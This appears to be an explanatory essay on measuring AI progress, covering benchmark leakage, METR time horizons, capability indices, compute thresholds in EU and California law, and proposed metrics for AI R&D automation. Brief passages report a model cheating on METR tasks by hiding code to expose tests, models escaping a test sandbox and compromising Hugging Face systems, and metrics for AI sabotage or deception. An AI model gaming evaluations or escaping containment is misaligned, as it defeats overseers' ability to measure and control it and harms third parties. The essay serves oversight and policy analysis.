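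Some models were nevertheless passing problems that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added about six points to its score. The tests for one of them required an option that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it recalled the option from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had another of its models, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three recited some of the material. Gemini, given little more than a problem's identification number, reproduced the fix, including the line numbers.

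This proves that the answers had leaked, but not how much the leak raised any model's score, and OpenAI gave no estimate. The audit also covered only problems that a model had failed, so it would have missed tests that were too lenient. Such tests exist too, since a study by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, found that many code changes that pass SWE-bench would not be accepted into the real projects (linked in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026).

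### Who can retire a benchmark?

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer leaks and no model that could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But it could not withdraw SWE-bench Verified, because the problems are public and anyone can run them.

Others kept using the benchmark. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, SWE-bench's makers had re-run their leaderboard on the current models, which Willison welcomed because companies usually report these scores themselves. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed" but still presents the benchmark, using the 484 problems that work on Epoch AI's system. In April, two months after the audit, the AI Index reported a score of nearly 100 percent of the human baseline, though its editors may have collected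 the data before OpenAI's announcement. Much of the rise they reported was real, since OpenAI says the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress at first, but the audit casts doubt on the last part.

OpenAI was not a neutral judge either. It had made the Verified version and competed on it, and in its audit it blamed the test for many of its own model's failures. But it published evidence of leakage in its own models as well as its rivals', with examples that others could check, and Epoch AI's label supports its conclusion.

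The American poverty line has survived for decades partly because program rules refer to it. An AI developer can drop a benchmark with a blog post, and has an incentive to when a rival takes the lead. A public audit of the benchmark offers some protection, because outsiders can then judge whether the developer's reason is a pretext. But nobody is responsible for correcting the old scores. When Britain changed its rules for counting the unemployed, its statisticians recalculated earlier years, but company announcements still show the original SWE-bench Verified scores from 2025.

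### Humanity's Last Exam

A benchmark's makers can also replace it themselves, as the makers of Humanity's Last Exam have done. Phan and colleagues (2025) built the exam from very hard questions collected from specialists in many disciplines, and rejected any that leading models could already answer. The best model at the time scored 8 percent on the full set. Lee reports a top score of 44.7 percent by April 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

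These figures exaggerate the improvement somewhat because of how the makers chose the questions. Suppose two equally good models each know the answers to a random half of a pool of 1,000 questions. If the makers keep only the 500 that the first model missed, it scores zero, while the second still gets about 250 right and scores 50 percent. Any later model has some of the second model's advantage. Tools matter as well, since a model that can search the web or run code has an easier task than one that cannot. Most of the questions had also been public for well over a year. But these effects alone cannot explain a rise from 8 to 74 percent, given everything else that models learned to do in the same period.

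The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on it. Refining a test can remove bad questions, but a version on which a model already scores this high will not stay informative for long.

### Measuring ability in human hours

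Officials can't learn much from an exam score about what a model can do outside the exam. METR tried to solve this by measuring tasks in working time, a unit everyone understands. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate. AISI also uses time horizons for cyber tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and averages the successful times using the geometric mean. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, because the square root of 1 × 4 is 2. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*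 (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically try each task, but that METR has no usable timing for 29 percent of its 228 tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

METR then runs the model on every task, now six times each. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs for the original study. The next step is to fit a curve linking the model's chance of success, p, to the task's human time in minutes, t:

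ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when the chance of success is 50 percent. On the right, a depends on the model's ability, and b on how much its chances fall each time a task doubles in length. The time horizon is the value of t that makes the right side zero. If a is 3 and b is 0.5, the time horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The model has a 73 percent chance of success on a 16-minute task and a 27 percent chance on one that takes a person over four hours. Its 80 percent time horizon is about 9 minutes.

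A 64-minute horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. People often misread it as how long the model can work alone, but AI agents usually finish much faster than people. The model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every hour-long task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

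METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

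The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The analyst also found that a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But their doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Like the British claimant count, METR's figures are therefore a better guide to the trend than to the level.

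### Running out of long tasks

METR can find the 50 percent point reliably only if it has some tasks that the model usually completes and some that the model usually fails. By 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed.

| Model | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
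| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first row comes from a January 2026 note in which METR (2026) says its intervals had historically covered a factor of about two in each direction. The second comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, and the third from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. In all three rows, the upper limit is much further from the estimate than the lower one. METR had enough easier tasks to show that the models were at least fairly good, but too few hard ones to show where they began to fail. For Mythos Preview, it could give only a minimum. In May 2026, it added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

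When a benchmark has few long tasks, a little luck or extra training can change the estimate considerably. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the models of late 2025, and argued that one or two more successes would lengthen a model's horizon significantly. It also pointed out that AI companies were training their models on this kind of work for commercial reasons. This distorts the measure less than falsifying theft values did in Washington, because the models do get better at the tasks, but it makes the chart a poorer guide to work they aren't trained to do.

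Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. Having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, and METR (2026) found that the old and new sets gave the same long-run result, a doubling every 196 days. METR's progress report for December to February already described the larger set as nearly saturated.

In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol created another difficulty by cheating on METR's tests. It hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass, and in another task it extracted source code describing the expected answer. METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and said its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve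 the report before METR could publish it.

METR extended its time horizon chart again on 20 November. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' (2026) report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, ends with "and are getting harder to measure", which fairly summarizes METR's current position. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that the new version includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that would take people about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

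METR also added tasks that a computer cannot grade. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. They did rate those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

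METR has handled this problem better than anyone handled SWE-bench Verified. It keeps its tasks private, which makes leaks less likely, and because it owns them, it could put a warning on its chart and then change the tasks. It may eventually have to stop measuring in human hours as well. A commenter on the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* expected that the original time horizon would at some point no longer be worth maintaining, and suggested cheaper methods, such as using AI to judge how hard a task is. Many of those methods would not give a result in human hours, which was the measure's main attraction.

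### Linking old tests to new ones

Epoch AI responds to saturation by combining many benchmarks into a single score, the Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the index, which uses item-response theory. This theory comes from educational testing and simultaneously estimates how hard each test is and how able each test-taker is. Schools can use it to compare pupils who sat different exams, provided that some pupils sat both.

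Suppose there are two benchmarks and three models:

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 90% | 10% |
| Model C | not tested | 50% |

In the simplest version of this method, the natural logarithm of a model's odds of success equals its ability minus the test's difficulty. If the old benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, model A's even odds on it give an ability of 0. Model B's odds are nine to one, so its ability is 2.2. B's odds on the new benchmark are one to nine, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2.2 above B's ability, or 4.4. Model C has even odds on the new benchmark, so its ability is also 4.4. Nobody tested C on the old benchmark, but its estimated ability is 4.4 higher than A's, and its predicted score there is almost 99 percent.

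This example depends entirely on Model B. If leaked answers had raised its old score from 90 to 95 percent, C's ability would be estimated at 5.1 instead of 4.4. A rise from 50 to 55 percent would have added only 0.2. A nearly saturated test is therefore a poor link, and leaks and faulty scoring matter most there. Epoch AI's index links many benchmarks and models, so one bad score does less damage, but a fault that affects many of the older tests would still distort it.

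The index can continue as long as someone keeps making harder tests, but its units mean nothing by themselves. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's method belongs to the same family of statistics. METR's method, however, ties ability to human time, which makes the result easier to interpret but harder to extend.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that any of these scales can show how fast AI is improving. As with the OECD's five levels, nobody has shown that the steps on them are equal. A higher score is still reasonable evidence that one model is better than another, but showing that progress has sped up takes more, because it requires comparing the sizes of two gains.

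### One index or several

One argument for a single index is that people notice it. In a 2009 report on measuring social progress, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi wrote that dashboards of separate indicators lack "the powerful attraction of a single headline figure". An index also gives a continuous series when individual tests stop being informative.

The case for a dashboard is that AI's abilities are too uneven for an average to describe them well. METR reported in a January note that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

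The economist Marc Fleurbaey argues in *On dashboards and indicators* (2026) that dashboards and indices belong together. An official with only a dashboard still has to weigh its parts against one another to decide anything, so anyone who decides consistently is using an index, even if nobody has written it down. An index without its parts is not much use either, because when it falls, people want to know why. Fleurbaey would choose the index first, based on a theory of what matters, and use it to decide what goes on the dashboard. Because people disagree about what makes a society good, he wants several indices, each with its own dashboard.

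Suppose a security agency will act if an AI model passes a set limit in hacking, in biology or in deceiving its overseers. Even if the agency shows the three results on a dashboard with no index, its rule amounts to an index equal to the worst of them. A general average would serve the agency badly, since a model can be unremarkable overall and exceptionally good at hacking. A labour ministry would need a different index, perhaps the share of paid work that AI can do.

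Fleurbaey's order of work is harder to follow for AI, though. Welfare economists have spent decades on the theory of how to combine many people's well-being into one number, and no comparable theory exists for AI ability in general. Epoch AI's index starts from the benchmarks that people happen to have run. It can help show whether progress has departed from its earlier trend, and Anthropic uses a capability index of this kind for that purpose. An official judging whether a particular model is dangerous would do better with a narrower index designed for that question.

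### Paid freelance work

The labour ministry could start with the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which measures how often AI agents do real, paid freelance projects at least as well as the human professionals did. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

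Such a measure is useful because results on tidy, automatically graded tasks are a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons derived from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google found for work inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the benchmark-based horizons from Epoch AI's index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

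The Remote Labor Index also has limits. Freelance projects come with a written brief and a clear end, which many jobs lack. Judging the quality of finished work takes longer than running an automatic test, and judges can disagree. Succeeding on 41 percent of projects also does not mean earning 41 percent of the money, because the AI's share of the value would be much smaller if it succeeded mainly on cheap projects. Price may not be a good guide to how difficult a project is for AI, either. According to METR's note, when OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether the models would succeed.

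The index still separates the leading models clearly. But the best model's odds of success rose about 27-fold in 13 months, and the same increase again would bring its success rate to about 95 percent by the end of 2027.

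## Training compute as a legal threshold

Benchmark scores are available only after a model is trained, and lawmakers wanted to know earlier which models to watch. In 2023 they began to base rules on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers whose models exceed a threshold, usually 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, must meet extra requirements, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents to the government.

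### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, from the chips it plans to use and the length of the run. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 35 percent of full speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The total is about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. To reach 10²⁶ in the same time, the company would need about 33,000 chips. These would cost roughly a billion dollars, so the higher threshold also exempted universities and small firms.

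Compute is a single number, whereas there are dozens of benchmarks that measure different things. It also tracked ability fairly well when lawmakers were writing these rules, and Epoch AI calls it "a useful proxy" for what models can do. But lawmakers care about harm, and to judge it by compute they have to assume that more compute makes a model more able and that a more able model is more dangerous.

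### The thresholds so far

| Rule | Threshold | What a developer above it must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the federal government about training, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | In force |
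| US AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Get a licence before exporting the trained model to most countries | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents | In force |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", and its developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also classify a model below this threshold as carrying systemic risk, based on evidence such as its test results or number of users.

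California has no such discretion. According to the California Department of Technology, a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers). Anyone who trains one must publish a transparency report when releasing it, and developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties, according to the National Law Review. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation.

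### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer training operations. In the paper that describes Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues estimate that the number needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. After about 15 months, a model below even the European threshold could match one that only just qualified as a frontier model in California.

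The sixfold figure is uncertain. Earlier work at Epoch AI put it closer to threefold, which would stretch the 15 months to about 25. Estimates based on benchmarks will also be too high if newer models saw more of the questions in training. But progress may have sped up since. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting unseen text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although bigger training runs could explain some of the speedup.

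The best evidence so far that the thresholds miss important models comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

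Vladimir Nesov replied to that post that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that exceeded 10²⁶ operations. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods discovered since could train an equally good model with about 10²⁶.

A Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model in California, however capable it is, and Anthropic does not owe the state a transparency report on it. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but another developer might not. The state's duty to report incidents also covers only frontier models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations did the same thing, California's rule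 would not require its developer to report it.

Kaplan also said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. This weakens another argument for using compute as a threshold, which is that outsiders can check it from a company's chips and electricity. Seidman and Couzens could look for thefts that Washington police had valued just below $50, but nobody outside the companies can look for training runs that stop just below 10²⁶, because developers seldom publish the number. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was avoiding the threshold, and using less compute also saves money.

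Neither threshold counts the operations a model performs after release, although many models do better when they run longer on a problem. When a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, the EU counts the compute used to produce those answers, but California's definition does not mention it.

### A first filter

The main defence of compute thresholds is that they are meant to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to measure risk precisely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them this way, for instance by requiring developers to notify a regulator. Tests of the model would then determine what precautions it needs. Regulators would update the threshold over time and add other measures.

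This is a reasonable defence against the objection that the threshold catches harmless models, because notification is a small burden for a developer. It does not help with dangerous models that fall below the threshold, since nobody gives them the closer look. The European Commission can partly address this gap by using its power to classify smaller models, but it first has to find out that a model is dangerous.

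How much the missed models matter depends on the kind of danger. A model that could break into most company networks in 2026 will do less damage in 2028 if defenders have used better models to repair their software. That risk depends on how far a model is behind the frontier, so a threshold that only the largest training runs exceed may work well enough. But instructions for making a pathogen stay just as dangerous when someone else has a better model. To keep covering every model with a fixed ability of that kind, regulators would have to cut the threshold about sixfold a year.

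They would then have to deal with many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Lawyers and researchers have worried more about this problem than about missed models. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California reviews its definitions yearly because cheaper computing could push more and more models past the threshold. Epoch AI warned that regulators would have to cope with many models or raise the threshold. Raising it would reduce paperwork but miss more models like the ones Kaplan described.

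A threshold could instead move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning found that if regulators covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the number covered would stay at 14 to 16 a year. But regulators would need to know the size of the largest run. If they had relied on the public estimates that Kaplan called too high, they would have set the threshold too high.

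### Other triggers

Some proposals base their thresholds on the company instead of the model. California already uses a revenue test for its heaviest duties. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would go further, with criteria that include the 10²⁶ compute threshold, a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and more than 500 employees working on AI.

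A company cannot get below these numbers by training more efficiently. They are also easier to check, at least for companies that publish accounts. But a company's size shows little about how dangerous its models are, and a small firm that copies last year's methods could build a dangerous model without meeting any of the criteria. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators wrote into the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

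Tests of ability measure what concerns lawmakers more directly than training compute does, but the results come late, and the tests become less useful as models reach top scores or cheat. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, faced a version of this choice in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. He said that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose information, so a poorly placed threshold does less harm than it would have under SB 1047.

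Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies set limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. Better algorithms lower the loss even when compute stays the same, so a loss limit avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. But it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of ability. OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, so regulators would need a shared set of text to compare companies, and would have to keep it out of everyone's training data.

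Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies account for all their compute, not just the amount used in one training run. Companies would log the purpose of each job, and auditors would check how much compute went to making models more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from 66 percent to 20 percent. Dean and Larsen think basic logging would be too easy to cheat, but extra checks could keep the error to about 6 percent. Their plan would catch efficient training runs that a threshold misses, because the experiments behind them also use compute. But it would require far more access to companies than any government now has.

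### Who may change the number

The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission kept the figure in its July 2025 guidelines, and there is no sign of a change since.

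The American executive order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the threshold and update it regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed a reporting rule with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked the order before the rule took effect.

California's legislators gradually took this power away from officials. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have issued regulations every year to update which models were covered, according to the California Legislature. If the agency failed to act, the original definition would have stayed in force, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, although the bill's dollar amounts would have risen automatically with inflation. In July 2025, SB 53 still let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. By September,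 legislators had removed that power and raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly. Business groups opposed the bill, but it is unclear whether they asked for this change.

The Department of Technology can now only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Its first report is due on 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the State of California's register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no reports as filed.

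The department must also aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know early whether the law covers them. These criteria favour keeping compute, which meets all three better than tests of ability do, even if outsiders can verify it less well than lawmakers assumed. The department must follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes, so Congress could end up setting California's threshold.

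The history of the poverty line shows a risk in splitting the work this way. In 1968 technical staff agreed on a higher line, but the officials who would have had to pay for it refused. Legislators who lower the compute threshold will likewise hear objections from every company it newly covers, while nobody in particular will complain if they leave it alone. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so a change in California could leave the states with different rules.

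A new law may overtake the review. In November 2026, experts advising Governor Newsom recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, outside testing throughout a model's development, and state powers to order a shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, plans to work with legislators on the proposals from January. To enforce the cap on using AI to design its successors, the state would have to know how much of a company's research AI was doing, which it could not learn from the size of a training run.

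## Measuring AI's role in research inside AI companies

AI companies hold almost all the evidence on how much of their research is done by AI, and there is no agreed way to measure that share.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define AI research and development (AI R&D) to include thinking of ideas, designing and running experiments, and analysing the results. They count any use of AI in this work as automation, from suggesting hypotheses to running whole teams of artificial researchers.

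Companies want to know whether their staff can still check what AI produces, but governments worry more about how fast AI improves. If better models help to build still better ones, dangerous abilities may arrive before the defences against them, while lawmaking gets no faster. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic itself thinks that slowing the technology, if possible, "would likely be a good thing".

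Automation could also make research easier to supervise, because AI systems leave detailed logs that people can audit with the help of other AI tools. Chan and colleagues therefore want to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

### What outsiders can see

METR has tried to measure AI's effect from outside the AI companies by timing experienced open-source programmers with and without AI. In early 2025, tasks took them 19 percent longer with AI. In a later experiment, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by about 18 percent for programmers from the original group and by about 4 percent for new recruits. Both results were compatible with no effect, but METR thought the gains could be much higher among the programmers and tasks that had dropped out of the experiment. An experiment that requires people to do some work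 without AI becomes harder to run as they come to depend on it.

Outsiders also see only the models that companies release. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The company's unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

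Sarma and colleagues conclude that the companies are best placed to track how far AI is speeding up AI research, and that outsiders' guesses would be far less reliable. But no company wants to be the only one to publish such figures, because rivals could learn from them and regulators might react.

### Fourteen proposed metrics

In March 2026, Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, and his team proposed fourteen metrics. The table gives the main weakness of each and who the team thinks should collect it. Where the team named no one, the last column lists who could.

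| Group | Metric | What it stands for | Main weakness | Who should collect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Tests are tidier than real research | Companies |
| | People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still add anything | Costly, and depends on who takes part | Companies |
| | Staged sabotage by an AI | Whether safeguards would catch it | The AI misbehaves on instruction, in an artificial setting | Needs a company's own systems |
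| | Tests for deception and similar behaviour | How much oversight models need | Models may recognise a test | Companies and outsiders already run them |
| | Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Pace of progress | Does not show the cause | Outsiders can partly estimate it |
| Surveys | Staff views of their own productivity | How much AI helps | Subjective | Companies, with outsiders writing questions |
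| | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | How far important choices depend on AI | Staff may understate it | Companies, reporting to government in confidence |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Which work people still do | Time is not output | Companies, with outsiders building the software |
| | Defects in AI's work | Whether people check it well enough | Some defects are hard to define or find | Companies |
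| | Attempts by AI to subvert research | How much oversight is needed | AI may hide them | Companies, reporting to government in confidence |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether AI is replacing people | Hiring changes for many reasons | Companies; outsiders can estimate headcount |
| | How compute is divided among activities | How much AI works inside the company | Companies use different categories | Companies, outsiders, and government in confidence |
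| | Compute's share of R&D spending | Shift from people to machines | Rises with any bigger training run | Companies, reporting to government in confidence |
| | Actions AI may take without approval | How much freedom AI has | Practice may differ from the rules | Companies |

The easiest of these measures to collect are by-products of running an organisation, like most of the government figures Biderman studied. Personnel departments already count researchers, and accountants already know what a company spends on chips. But these figures are weak evidence about oversight, which is harder to measure. A company that spends $2 billion on research staff and $6 billion on research computing has a compute share of 75 percent. If its computing bill rises to $18 billion with the same staff spending, the share becomes 90 percent, but the extra money might have gone to running thousands of AI researchers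 or to one large training run.

Counting defects in AI's work would show more about oversight, but a company would first have to label which parts of each program or analysis AI had produced, and then decide what counts as a defect. That decision is fairly straightforward for code, but reasonable people may disagree about whether a scientific argument is flawed, and the mistake may be discovered years later.

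Chan's team starts from a rough causal theory, in which automation affects both the pace of progress and the oversight gap, and ties each metric to it. That makes its metrics closer to what Sheldon and Land called analytic indicators than most of the figures in *Social Indicators, 1973* were. But most of the theory is untested, and the team admits that many of the metrics record only automation that has already happened. Progress could also depend on one last task that only people can do, such as choosing the direction of research. The metrics might then show almost complete automation before progress had sped up much, and barely move when AI took over that task and progress suddenly accelerated.

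### Researchers' time and high-stakes decisions

To measure how researchers spend their time, a company would install software that uses AI to sort what is on their screens into activities. These would include traditional research, such as writing code, designing experiments and reading papers, and work with AI, such as instructing it, reviewing its output and correcting its mistakes. The company would track the average and median share of time spent on each activity. A shift from writing code to reviewing AI's code would be good evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and it could not distinguish careful review from inattentive scrolling. Staff may also object to having their screens monitored.

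The decisions metric is a short survey attached to the approvals a company already requires, for example before it starts a large training run. The people involved would say whether AI had supplied the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo or raised a risk that changed the decision, and whether they had adopted its recommendation largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial AI had been and describe how anyone had checked its work. Chan and colleagues expect some researchers to understate AI's part to protect their reputations.

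Suppose two companies begin with the same figures and both automate much of their coding.

| | Both companies, before | Company A, after | Company B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing code | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| Time spent reviewing AI's work | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| Major decisions that largely followed AI's recommendation | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The decisions survey alone would make the two companies look identical. The time figures show that people at Company B rely on AI just as much but check it far less. That might still be safe if the AI had become very reliable, so the company would also need to know how often the AI's work was defective. Chan and colleagues say it would be a serious concern if AI's part in major decisions and the defects in its work both increased.

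Even Company A may be falling behind on code review. Its researchers increased their review time fivefold, from two hours of a 40-hour week to ten. If AI raised the amount of code eightfold, each piece of code now gets about three-eighths less human review time.

### From faster coding to faster progress

In July 2026, METR (2026) examined an eightfold rise in code at Anthropic and showed that it fits two very different situations. In one, AI makes coding at least 23 times faster, but extra code is not worth much because researchers still have to think and wait for experiments. In the other, AI speeds up coding much less, but extra code is so valuable that researchers produce a lot of it.

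The time metric could help tell these apart. Output is speed multiplied by time, so if coding is 23 times faster and output is eight times higher, researchers must be spending about a third as much time coding as before. If coding is four times faster, they must be spending twice as much time on it.

Staff surveys are easier to run but less reliable. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on an employee survey to argue that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence because of its size and wording, and because people find it hard to judge their own gains from AI. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report also depended heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

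Surveys can also fail to distinguish speed from value, which METR (2026) tried to separate in a survey of its own. If AI lets a researcher draw twenty charts in the time two used to take, she draws charts ten times faster. But if she needed only two, her work is worth little more than before.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR infers from the pace of AI progress how much faster researchers must be. Cotra starts from the idea that a model's ability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add up. If each contributes one unit of growth a year, doubling the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one requires software to contribute three units, or three times as much as before.

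Improving software takes compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement with the same experimental compute takes nine (3²) times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

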